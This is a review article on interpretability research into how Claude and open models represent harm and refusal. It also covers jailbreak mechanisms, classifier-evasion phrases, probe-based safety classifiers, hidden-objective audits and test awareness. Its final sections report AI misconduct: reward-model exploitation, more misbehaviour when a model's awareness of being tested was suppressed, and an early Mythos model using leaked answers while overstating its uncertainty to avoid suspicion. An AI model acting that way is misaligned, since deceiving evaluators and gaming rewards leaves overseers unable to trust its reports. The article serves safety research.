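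The selected neurons alone produced refusals for every harmful request in BeaverTails, but a set that produced refusals for all requests, harmful or not, would score the same. The removal results are more informative, although the researchers had also chosen the neurons so that the model would comply without them. Independent searches on the same model found sets that overlapped by only 26%, so the method doesn't identify a unique refusal circuit.

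Yu and colleagues then followed Llama through early safety finetuning. They started each circuit search from the previous result, and the overlap between successive circuits fell from 98% to 78% over 20 checkpoints. After several checkpoints, the overlap with the original circuit was about 60%. Finetuning seems to both strengthen an existing mechanism and change it considerably.

In another experiment, they restricted safety finetuning to the circuit they had found in each starting model. Over four runs on Llama, harmful requests succeeded 5.5% of the time on average, compared with 20.3% when they finetuned the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Finetuning the existing circuit is therefore a good way to make a model safer, although finetuning other neurons also helps.

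A weaker version of the Haiku hypothesis fits these open models better than the simplest one. In the weaker version, pretraining leaves some weak connections between harm and refusal, and finetuning extends them to many more requests. The simplest version, in which pretraining supplies only concepts and finetuning supplies all the connections, is probably wrong for these models. Nobody has published the comparison that would show which version is right for Haiku.

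### What Haiku's features share with Sonnet's

The Haiku and Sonnet studies use different models, dictionaries and feature numbering, so none of the features traced in Haiku is from the Sonnet list.

| | Claude 3 Sonnet, May 2024 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of dictionary | Sparse autoencoder | Cross-layer transcoder |
| What it reproduces | The residual stream at the middle layer | MLP outputs throughout the model |
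| Main evidence about refusals | Attribution to the word "cannot" on one prompt | Attribution graphs, interventions and global weights |
| Interactions between features | Not traced | Traced, apart from effects on attention patterns |

The two papers describe similar kinds of feature. Sonnet's feature for backdoors in code (34M/1385669) resembles the Haiku features for backdoors in hacking, and its feature for various kinds of criminal behaviour (1M/106594) resembles the one for criminals. In Haiku, such features contribute to harmful-request features. It's reasonable to suspect that their Sonnet counterparts did something similar, but the steering results showed that a shared label is weak evidence of a shared function.

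Sonnet's general harm feature, which has the highest attribution towards "cannot", is harder to classify. Like Haiku's harmful-request features, it covers many kinds of harm and promotes a refusal. But Templeton and colleagues describe it as active on *texts* about drugs, slurs, violence and similar subjects, whereas Haiku's harmful-request features are mostly active when a user *asks* for something harmful. The Sonnet feature might be a broad specific-harm feature, an early version of a harmful-request feature, or a mixture of the two. Comparing its activation on a news report about drug dealing and on a request for drug recipes would help distinguish these possibilities.

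The Sonnet list has no heading for harmful requests or refusals, perhaps because the Sonnet dictionaries were trained only on text like that used in pretraining. Haiku dictionaries trained only on such text had very few refusal features. Much of the Sonnet list may therefore describe only the start of the path to a refusal.

### Recognising harm without refusing

If recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, a model should sometimes do one without the other. Several studies from 2026 found this in open models. They mostly used directions computed from averages rather than individual dictionary features, so their results are only roughly comparable to the Haiku graphs.

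In *HARC* (2026), Chua, Wu and colleagues measured a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B. They calculated each by subtracting the average activity on 300 harmless prompts from the average on 300 harmful ones. They took the harmfulness direction from the last token of the user's instruction and the refusal direction from a token just after it, where the model is about to reply. The two directions were most similar around layer 12 and nearly at right angles in the late layers. The researchers found the same general structure in five model families.

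The researchers then looked at successful jailbreaks. Prompts that gave the model a new persona left the harmfulness signal strong but suppressed the refusal signal. Requests hidden in computer code suppressed both. Prompts that reworded the request suppressed the harmfulness signal but activated the refusal signal, yet the model still complied. That result doesn't fit the researchers' summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, and it shows that a strong refusal signal does not guarantee a refusal.

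The harmfulness signal generally returned once the model began to write a harmful reply, even when it had been missing from the prompt. Chua and colleagues therefore finetuned the model to make both signals respond together, in the prompt and in the reply. This reduced the average jailbreak success rate by a factor of 4.67 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

The language of a request can also affect whether detecting harm leads to a refusal. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages that may refuse a request in English but comply with it in a language with less training data. The harm direction was almost the same in English and the Indian languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 at layer 11. The model detected the harm in both cases, so the failure came between detection and refusal.

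A refusal may also depend on only a small part of what a model represents about right and wrong. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes experiments on the open model OLMo that swapped parts of its internal activity between prompts. Swapping a single harm direction affected refusals about as much as swapping a much larger set of moral directions, but the model's moral judgments kept changing as the set grew. In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-OSS could detect harm and then reason its way out of refusing.

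## What the graphs miss, and harm-related features that fire in unexpected places

Anthropic's published graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusals show cases where the method worked, and the researchers call their published cases "undoubtedly a biased sample". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what Haiku computes.

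The bleach and ammonia graph is therefore good evidence that Haiku can get from a specific danger to a refusal through harmful-request features, but poor evidence of how often it refuses that way. Refusals with short, clear paths are more likely to produce readable graphs, so the readable graphs could make refusals look simpler than they usually are. The averages over 200 harmful prompts help a little because they don't depend on each graph being readable, but they come from the same kind of graph and have the same gaps.

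### What a graph leaves out

Some of the gaps in the graphs arise because the feature dictionary reconstructs the model's activations imperfectly. Haiku's cross-layer transcoder (CLT) uses an average of about 235 features per token and still has a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. The graphs represent this error as nodes with no incoming edges, so researchers can't trace a path back past them.

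Ameisen and colleagues describe a disguised request for malware, which Haiku refused. Refusal-related features were active just before the reply, but almost all the nodes on the disguised text were error nodes, so the researchers could not tell what had activated those features. They note that the dictionary handles typical text better than unusual prompts like this one. People trying to get around a refusal often write unusual prompts, so graphs may work worst on the prompts that matter most for safety. If such a graph contains no malware feature, Haiku may still have represented the malware in a way that the dictionary missed.

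Graphs also treat Haiku's attention patterns as given. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but did not show how Haiku had identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where this gap made their graphs "essentially useless". If a harm feature changes which tokens Haiku draws on, the graph has no edge for that effect, so the feature could look unimportant even if a refusal depended on it.

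A third gap is that graphs normally show only active features. This matters most when a model fails to refuse, because the reason may be that a harm feature stayed off. Tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt, too many to add to the graph. For the "can't answer" features, the researchers got around this by comparing a question about a famous person with one about an invented person. Comparing a direct request with a disguised one could similarly reveal missing harm features, but only if the researcher already suspects what the disguised prompt means.

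Features can also be narrower than their labels. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features seemed to become less general as the dictionary grew. The label "harmful request" could similarly cover many features, each active on only some harmful requests. If suppressing one of them had no effect, the group could still be important.

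Finally, the CLT may reach the same result as Haiku by a different method. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting a list, which many algorithms can do. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small artificial model in which a CLT replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. The CLT's explanation matched the model's behaviour but hid the chain. This fault would remove steps from a refusal graph rather than add them, so it gives no reason to doubt that Haiku has intermediate steps between recognising a danger and refusing, and Haiku may have more of them than the graph shows.

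Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well their replacement models predict the effects of a change. One layer after the change, the predicted and actual effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. An edge between two nearby features is therefore more reliable than a prediction about a refusal many layers later. The researchers also usually tried interventions at several layers and used the one with the largest effect, which is another reason not to treat the published results as typical.

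### A disguised request that Haiku began to answer

Several of these gaps appear in the case mentioned earlier, where someone disguised a request for instructions to make a weapon. Haiku refuses the direct request immediately, but it began to answer the disguised one and refused only partway through.

By the time Haiku had named the weapon in its reply, features for the weapon and for a "how to" request were active, but harmful-request features were weak. The researchers found two plausible harmful-request features active on the weapon's name, at about 30% and 10% of their strength on the direct request. Two others fired slightly earlier, at around 2%. Weak harmful-request features therefore do not show that a request is harmless.

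The graph can't explain why these features were so weak, because it shows only the influences on features that are active. The researchers hypothesize that Haiku had represented the weapon and the request for instructions separately, without combining them into a request to make the weapon. The steering experiment described earlier supports this. Without steering, the features for making the weapon reached roughly 80% of their usual strength once Haiku had restated the task in its reply.

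Another experiment shows how much attention can matter. The researchers switched off a group of features that seemed to help Haiku switch from complying to refusing. When they held attention fixed, as the graphs do, Haiku mostly refused more directly. When they let attention respond to the change, Haiku kept complying. Someone who saw only the first result would have concluded that these features affect only the wording of the refusal.

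### A disguised request that Haiku refused

In April 2025, Anthropic described a different disguise for the same request, which Haiku refused at once. The researchers had planned to use this disguise as a baseline and expected Haiku's behaviour to fall between its responses to the direct request and the more successful disguise.

The graph at first resembled those for the other two cases, with features for the weapon activating harmful-request features, which promoted a refusal. But the researchers found no contribution from features specifically for making the weapon, which had been important in those cases. The weapon features alone could not explain the refusal, because one that seemed to promote it was even more active on a harmless safety question that Haiku answered. When the researchers traced the harmful-request features further back, they mostly reached error nodes.

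The graph still suggested a useful test. If the word for making the weapon had little influence, replacing it should not change the response much. The researchers kept the disguise but changed the request to a harmless question about detecting the weapon. Haiku refused again, and its reply wrongly implied that the user had asked how to make one. Haiku answered the same question fully and helpfully when the researchers used the other disguise.

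One disguise therefore made Haiku less likely to refuse, while the other made it more likely. The researchers speculate that the second disguise resembled jailbreaks Haiku had learned during training to refuse, but they found no feature for disguised text that would confirm this. Without the graph, they might have assumed that both refusals had the same cause.

The wording of the mistaken refusal seems to have come from how Haiku began the sentence. Once it had started to refuse, it had to name something harmful, and making the weapon was a plausible choice. When the researchers strongly suppressed the refusal features, Haiku described the question correctly. A refusal that names a harm is therefore weak evidence that the user asked for that harm.

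The April update also shows that a feature's top examples can be misleading. The public examples for some features in the graph seemed specifically about making the weapon, which appeared to contradict the researchers' account. The researchers had labelled these features using a different, internal set of texts. They argue that the public sample was too narrow, and wrote new prompts to show this.

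One feature in the weapon group reached 114.9% of its highest public activation on an invented username containing the weapon's name, but only 89.3% on a question about how to make the weapon. "The weapon's name" is therefore a better label than "making the weapon". A harmful-request feature was almost as active on a question about what a notorious book contains (78.2%) as on a request for instructions (78.8%). Someone using only the public examples could have given both features labels more precise and alarming than the evidence justified.

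### Wrong answers for users with harmful plans

In the November 2025 study described earlier, statements of harmful intent made Haiku get about half of 129 two-choice questions wrong. Because each question has a known answer, researchers can check separately whether Haiku represents the correct answer and whether it gives that answer.

Anthropic tested other explanations this way before settling on interference from refusal features. The harmful statement usually had not changed which answer Haiku represented as correct. The attention heads that select answers often did not favour the right option, as they would have if Haiku had selected it and then switched to the wrong one in a later layer.

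In a more targeted experiment, the researchers changed only the "refuse and redirect" feature's contribution to the queries of some middle-layer attention heads. This restored accuracy just as well as steering the feature everywhere, which strengthens the case for interference.

In a broad sample of text, the feature is active when a user asks for something harmful and the model offers an alternative. A reader of those examples would expect a polite refusal with a safer suggestion, not a plain wrong answer.

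The researchers also looked for other features that interact with "refuse and redirect" in the same heads, and found one for users listing medical symptoms. Haiku typically declines to diagnose these users and recommends a doctor, and a similar mechanism seems at least partly responsible. A refusal feature may therefore be active even when the user has no harmful intent.

The "correct answer" feature favoured the wrong option in about 7% of cases, or roughly nine questions, and the researchers have not explained why. They also do not yet fully understand how the refusal feature interacted with parts of Haiku's activity that the dictionary did not capture.

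Tools for studying attention are improving. The November study used features from *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which explains attention patterns by interactions between features and adds this information to attribution graphs. Anthropic's interpretability team has also introduced HeadVis, a tool for examining individual attention heads, on its Transformer Circuits Thread website, with examples from Haiku. According to its description, a head can behave quite differently on a broad range of text than on a specific dataset, so the answer-selecting heads might do other things outside multiple-choice questions.

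### A feature for a fictional study that fires in every conversation

The clearest case of a feature firing in an unexpected place comes from the model in the auditing experiment mentioned earlier. Anthropic trained this model to have a hidden goal, which was to exploit the biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. "Bias" here means a scoring quirk, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate, not social prejudice.

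The model learned about these biases from made-up documents describing a fictional Oxford study. Further training rewarded it for acting on some of the biases and penalised it for mentioning them. It then began to act on others it had read about but had not been trained to act on, which suggests it had learned a general strategy of getting high scores from reward models.

The researchers trained a CLT with 10 million features on this model, using only pretraining text, which included the made-up documents but no conversations between a user and an assistant. In that text, one feature fired almost exclusively on passages about the fictional study or its biases. The researchers then tested this feature and five related ones on 100 short questions and statements, both as plain text and in conversation format.

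| Feature | Active in conversations | Active on plain versions |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional study and its biases | 100% | 1% |
| Related feature 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Related feature 2 | 19% | 1% |
| Related feature 3 | 68% | 0% |
| Related feature 4 | 92% | 0% |
| Related feature 5 | 100% | 3% |

The only plain text that activated the main feature was a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, which relates to one of the biases. In conversations, the feature activated regardless of the subject. The researchers conclude that the model had made the biases part of its assistant character.

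The dictionary's training data contained no conversations, so it may simply have been misfiring on an unfamiliar format. To test whether the features had any effect, the researchers suppressed them as a group in three examples.

| Behaviour | Normally | With the features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the poem it has just written | About 48% | About 12% |
| Mentioning 911, the US emergency number, after listing law schools | 42% | 6% |
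| Encouraging the user to vote after listing law schools | 56% | 0% |
| Best ingredient to put in a soup | Chocolate | Vegetables |

The model had never practised the first two behaviours, so these results support a general strategy. They also make a simple misfire unlikely, since suppressing features that did nothing would not have changed the answers in this way. The graphs are also consistent with this, as the bias features received most of their input from features for conversations and AI, then combined with features for poetry or law to promote the relevant behaviour.

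In the graph for the soup example, the bias features contributed only weakly to "chocolate". Features for subjects such as herbs and aromatics, which fire on recipes that have nothing to do with chocolate, contributed more. The researchers think training gave the model a direct tendency to mention chocolate whenever the subject was food. A label such as "herbs" could accurately describe the text that activates one of these features without indicating that the feature also promotes "chocolate".

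Someone labelling the main feature based on pretraining text would probably have called it "a fictional study of reward-model biases". That label would be accurate for the text, but it wouldn't show that the feature is active whenever the model talks to a user. An auditor reading a list of labels could easily skip it as trivia.

The Sonnet list could have the same problem, because its top examples also include no conversations between Claude and its users. A feature labelled "scam emails" might be inactive in most conversations, or active in many that have nothing to do with fraud. The hidden-goal model doesn't show which is more likely, because Anthropic gave it an unusual goal and supplied documents about that goal. Anthropic could repeat the test on Sonnet by running 100 short texts in both formats and recording the activations of all 90 features, which would take only 200 runs.

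### Labelling graphs automatically

A person can take an hour or two to annotate a single graph, so researchers have tried to automate the process. Three studies from 2026, all on open models, compare automatic grouping or labelling with human work.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from five top examples and the output tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. The model then sorted the descriptions into supernodes. The cost was about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a larger one.

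In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that top examples are not enough, because they mainly show what happens near the token where a unit fires. In Llama 3.1 8B, the preceding eight tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers. *ADAG* therefore labels groups using two other measurements: how much each earlier token contributed to the group's activity, and how much the group contributed to each possible next token.

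Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, instead test each feature on four or five new prompts and assign its role by fixed rules. On the original prompt, one feature appeared to detect the word "is". On the new prompts, it fired on various small words, usually just before "capital", so its role was to promote that word.

| Study | Test | Human | Automatic |
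|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Finding the group's feature among ten descriptions | 66.6% | 80.8% |
| Patel and colleagues | Finding the texts that activate the group | 81.8% | 81.7% |
| Arora and colleagues | Predicting which tokens activate the group (correlation) | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Arora and colleagues | Predicting the group's effect on the next token (correlation) | 0.648 | 0.812 |
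| Birardi and Paulo | Changing the model's answer to a chosen capital | 38 of 49 | 40 of 49 |

Automatic labels do about as well as human ones in these tests, and sometimes better, but the tests are narrow and some of them favour the automatic labels. The pipeline from Patel and colleagues groups features by their descriptions, and the first test then checks whether those descriptions fit together. People may group features for other reasons, such as their position in the graph. Arora and colleagues compared the best of 20 automatic descriptions for each group with one expert's description, and tested only eight groups from one circuit.

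Birardi and Paulo's test has the advantage of measuring effects on the model's answers. For each of 49 US states, they suppressed features for that state and strengthened features for Texas, then checked whether the model answered "Austin". Randomly chosen features never produced this change. However, human labels existed only for the Texas graph, so both conditions used automatic labels for the other states. The method worked less well on some other subjects. It succeeded for 77.8% of pairs of fictional characters and their authors, but only 18.9% of pairs of paintings and their painters.

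Most of these tests concern simple facts. Arora and colleagues also studied a case closer to the problem of labelling harm features, a prompt that sometimes led Llama 3.1 8B to give dangerous advice about pills. Without steering, 28% of its replies were harmful. The table shows the effect of switching off or doubling three groups of neurons.

| Automatic label | Harmful replies, group off | Harmful replies, group doubled |
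|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

Switching off the first group had the effect expected from its label, but switching off the other two had the opposite of the expected effects. Switching off the second eliminated the harmful replies, and switching off the third doubled their share. A safety team that relied on these labels could have suppressed the wrong group. Each figure comes from only 50 replies, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance.

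Human labels can be wrong too. Ameisen and colleagues labelled Haiku's arithmetic features from their top examples and made numerous mistakes. For instance, they thought a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was for sums ending in 5. They could correct these errors by testing the features on all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100. There is no similar table of every possible refusal, and they expected refusal features, with their many gradations, to be much harder to label. Automatic labelling doesn't yet solve this problem, since Patel and colleagues found their automatic labels too coarse for arithmetic.

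*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations from a system based on Claude Opus 4.1 with those in six published analyses. The system seemed competitive, but some disagreements exposed weaknesses in the human work. For example, researchers had labelled one attention head as attending to the previous token, but in a broader test it attended most to that token in only 42% of cases. Opus could also reproduce some published findings from memory or guess them from superficial clues, so agreement with a human label is weak evidence that either label is right.

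Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided this problem by using 84 small transformers with known internal mechanisms. Agents had to assign each of 163 components to one of five roles and describe what it did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 79% of the roles right, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. Detailed descriptions were harder, with a best average score of 0.59 out of 1.

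The stronger agents usually began with reasonable hypotheses but often failed to test them properly. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. The tasks involved operations such as counting and sorting, which have exact right answers. Researchers have no such answer to check against for a feature labelled "harmful request", so an agent's ability to design and run good tests would matter even more.

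## Harm features as detectors and audit tools in later Claude models

Since 2024, Anthropic has tried using features to detect harmful user requests and to audit models for problems that ordinary tests might miss.

Linear probes are a much simpler tool than features for detecting harmful text. A probe multiplies each number in the model's raw activity by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a high total indicates harmful text. Training a probe requires labelled examples of harmful and harmless text, but no dictionary of features. Training a dictionary is therefore worthwhile only if its features detect harm better than a probe does or have some other advantage.

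### Detecting prompts about biological weapons

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, October 2024) compared two classifiers on harmful and harmless prompts related to biological weapons. Both read the residual stream at the middle layer. One gave a weight to each feature, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero, while the other gave a weight to each raw activation value. The researchers trained both on synthetic prompts and tested them on several other sets, including one labelled "human".

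The comparison covered a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet. Sonnet's features came from a new dictionary of about a million, trained with extra biology text. On the synthetic sets, features did as well as raw activity or slightly better, provided the classifier used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. On the "human" set for Sonnet, raw activity did slightly better.

Features had a clearer advantage on prompts that the researchers had translated into languages such as Korean or converted into encodings such as base64. The feature classifier had a 0.96 probability of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, compared with 0.90 for the raw classifier. But the researchers trained the dictionary behind this result on data that was 90% biology, so a team would need to know which harm it wanted to detect before training the dictionary.

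The formulas from the first section help to explain why the two methods usually score so similarly. At a single token, the raw activity **x** is the dictionary's reconstruction plus an error, so a probe with weights **w** computes

**w** · **x** = **w** · **b** + Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**) (**w** · **d**ᵢ) + **w** · error(**x**)

The middle term is a weighted sum of feature values, so a classifier that can use every feature can copy any probe, except for what the probe gets from the error. When Bricken and colleagues also gave the feature classifier information from the error, it did as well as a classifier using raw activity in the cases where it had previously done worse.

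More surprisingly, a classifier that used only the error did about as well as the others. The researchers suggest that shrinkage may be responsible, because when the dictionary underestimates a feature's strength, the missing part stays in the error, where a classifier can still use it.

The main benefit of features was that people could read them, which revealed a weakness in both classifiers. The feature-based classifier treated a feature for academic formatting instructions, such as word counts, as strong evidence of harmlessness. These instructions have nothing to do with harm, but most of the synthetic prompts that contained them happened to be harmless. When the researchers added similar phrases to 300 harmful prompts, both classifiers passed almost all of them as harmless. A similar search through the raw activity found only phrases of thanks, which did not often get harmful prompts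 past either classifier.

The researchers also found that the dictionary and the classifier should be trained on text with the same conversation format as the model's training text. Anthropic trained the published Sonnet dictionaries on text that included no conversations, so a detector built from the 90 listed features would start at a disadvantage.

Bricken and colleagues conclude that features add a lot of complexity and that raw activity may be the better choice when performance matters most.

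### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a broader task, detecting harmful intent on any subject in prompts to the open model Gemma 2 9B, and got a worse result for features. They had expected a few well-chosen features to handle unfamiliar prompts better than a probe, which can more easily learn accidental patterns.

The roughly 4,000 training examples combined harmful requests from one dataset with harmless ones from another. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks. Other prompts contained harmful-sounding text but asked for something innocent, such as the number of words in it. The final test used 3,850 prompts from different datasets, along with jailbreaks and innocent instructions that had not appeared in training.

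The probe scored 0.999 on the final test, on the same scale as before. No single feature could even fit the training examples, but about 20 together could. Those features also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they lost more accuracy than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The first dictionaries were trained on text without real chatbot replies. Further training on conversations closed about half the gap. Adding the probe's training prompts to the dictionary training data made no clear difference, unlike adding biology text in Anthropic's study. A probe that could read only the dictionary's reconstruction scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one that read the raw activity, so the reconstruction left out some of the information about intent.

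Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not help much. The dictionary may also have missed some relevant directions, or learned accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones. The graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku fit the first explanation fairly well, since dozens of features consistently influenced its refusals.

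The comparison slightly favoured the probe in one respect. While inspecting features, the team noticed that a feature for question marks separated the two groups of training prompts very well, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this difference and other accidental ones before the final comparison, which probably kept the probe from learning them too.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, another study from 2025, reports that simple methods without a dictionary could find similar flaws in datasets. It also found no way of adding feature-based classifiers to ordinary ones that consistently improved the results.

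Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but they still expect features to be useful for investigating strange, unexplained behaviour, which is closer to auditing than to detection.

### The probes that guard Claude

Anthropic has chosen probes on raw activations for the detectors it uses on customer traffic. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues presented an early version in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They trained probes on the largest of several models in the Claude 3 Sonnet family, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were requests for information about making biological weapons.

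A detector for customer traffic must raise very few false alarms. If ten prompts in every million are dangerous, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would raise about 10,000 false alarms while catching at most ten dangerous prompts. The researchers therefore compared detectors at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, giving extra weight to the lower rates.

One of the best probes scored every token, smoothed the scores along the prompt and took the highest value. It used perhaps 0.1% as much compute as the main model. It did better than a separate classifier that used 2%, but worse than one that used 9%. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest classifier, since averaging can dilute the signal from a short dangerous passage in a long text.

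None of the attackers in that study knew about the probes or targeted them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a much tougher test of a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe reads the activity at every layer while Claude writes its reply. If the probe's score passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 also examines the conversation. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

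The probe's training labels applied to whole conversations. A conversation that ends with instructions for a weapon may begin with an innocent chemistry question, and the probe shouldn't learn to flag the question. The researchers therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm by itself.

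The table compares this system with three earlier designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed enough answers to more than five of the test's eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Customer traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
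| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The compute saving is convincing, since the new system uses about an eighth of the compute of the next most efficient design. The security improvement is less certain, because testers found one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, and two classifiers in sequence would have had one or two in the same number of attempts at their measured rate. The new system also refuses slightly more customer traffic than the two classifiers in sequence, and the probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

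Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a plain-language summary, gives several reasons for using probes. They need almost no extra computation because they reuse activity that Claude already produces, and they catch cases that the external classifier misses. Anthropic also argues that attackers will find Claude's internal activity harder to manipulate than its output. That may be true in general, but the formatting phrases from the 2024 study fooled a raw-activity classifier almost every time.

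Cunningham, Wei and colleagues mention feature-based classifiers only as related work and report no comparison with them, so explaining why they preferred raw activity takes some guesswork. One obvious possibility is that probes on raw activity need far less computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on all 46 layers of a model with 4,096 dimensions takes about 377,000 operations per token. Calculating a million features at just one layer of that model would take about 8.6 billion, roughly as many as running a separate model with four billion parameters.

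But the amount of computation doesn't fully explain this, because a detector that uses only 20 features needs to calculate only those 20, which would take fewer operations than the probe. A better explanation may be that the probe worked best when it read every layer, whereas the Sonnet dictionaries cover only one. Simplicity probably matters too, since a company that already has labelled examples of a harm can train a probe on them directly. The published comparisons give little reason to expect a dictionary to do better.

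Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites the earlier Anthropic study as evidence that a probe backed by a larger classifier can achieve most of that classifier's performance while using little more compute than the probe alone.

### Finding a hidden objective

A probe can detect only the kind of harm in its training examples, but an auditor may not know what is wrong with a model, or whether anything is. Features might be more useful in an audit because a dictionary learns them without labels, so it may contain some that nobody thought to look for.

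*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes one such audit, the blind test mentioned earlier. Anthropic taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku about 52 invented biases of reward models and trained it to exploit 47 of them. To succeed, a team had to explain that the model was exploiting these biases and identify them.

The fastest team used features. In a search that took 90 minutes, one researcher gave the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active. One feature's top examples were about reward-model biases and came from the documents Anthropic had planted in the training data.

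Anthropic's researchers at first thought they had extracted information that the model had learned but would not reveal. But an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query, found the planted documents just as well using the same prompt. The prompt and the documents were both about unwanted behaviour by AI systems, so the researchers might not have needed the model's internal activity.

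Features did better in a second test, which started from an odd output, an omelette recipe that included chocolate. Searching the training data for similar text found only other recipes, but some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were for reward-model biases. The researchers turned these features on and off and showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

The second step was essential because the graphs of this model showed that its main bias feature is active in every conversation. Finding the feature active in the recipe would not by itself connect it to the chocolate.

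Of the four teams, only the three that succeeded could search the training data. Anthropic considers this access crucial but cautions that a real model's problem may not come from a small set of documents. It also acknowledges that the exercise doesn't show whether interpretability adds value to audits in practice. Four teams would be too few to show this even if all of them had relied on features.

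### Whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 suspected a test

In an audit of a real model, the model may also suspect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, which makes a good result less reassuring. Sometimes the model mentions this suspicion in its written reasoning, but it might suspect a test without mentioning it.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, published in September 2025, compares the model's internal activity at different stages of training. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, features related to evaluations, including one labelled "AI safety", became active more often as training went on.

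The researchers then suppressed such features in scenarios like a series of emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. Anthropic concluded that the model's recognition of tests "grew more salient during training and influences some of its alignment-relevant behavior". Even with the features suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

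*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a commentary on a research proposal from Google DeepMind, gives the change in one measure of misbehaviour as 0% to 8%. Its author finds the higher figure more believable. That is reasonable if the suppressed features represent only the model's suspicion that it is being tested. But suppressing a feature labelled "AI safety" might also make a model less concerned about safety, which would increase misbehaviour for a different reason.

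One way to separate these explanations would be to suppress the same features in situations that give no hint of a test. If misbehaviour increased there too, the features would have to do more than detect tests.

### Rule-breaking and concealment in the Mythos models

By 2026, Anthropic was using features on a much larger scale. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on "large-scale monitoring of internal activations" during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. An outside summary, *Section 4b*, describes an automated system that chose features for concepts such as deception, distress, suspicion of being tested and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). The system sampled transcripts from training, flagged those at the 99th percentile of activation, and grouped and filtered the results.

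This is a good way to decide which transcripts people should read, but it cannot by itself show how common deception is. A cut-off taken from the same set of transcripts will pick out about one in a hundred of them, whether the model deceived people in thousands of cases or in none.

According to *White-Box Interpretability*, the dictionary came from a layer about two-thirds of the way through a version of the model that had been through some of its later training. The researchers used attribution, as the Sonnet team did with the word "cannot", to find features that mattered in a particular episode. The feature labels include "snooping and stealthy investigation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

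*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a companion summary, describes a case where these methods were informative. An early version of Mythos Preview ran a database query that was too broad and accidentally saw answers it was not supposed to use. It submitted a leaked value anyway and overstated its uncertainty so the answer would not look suspiciously exact. Features for rationalising theft, avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active at the time.

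The researchers also used an "activation verbalizer", a tool that describes internal activity in words. Its description mentioned cheating with "plausible deniability". The two methods read the same internal activity, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, but the model's actions support the same conclusion.

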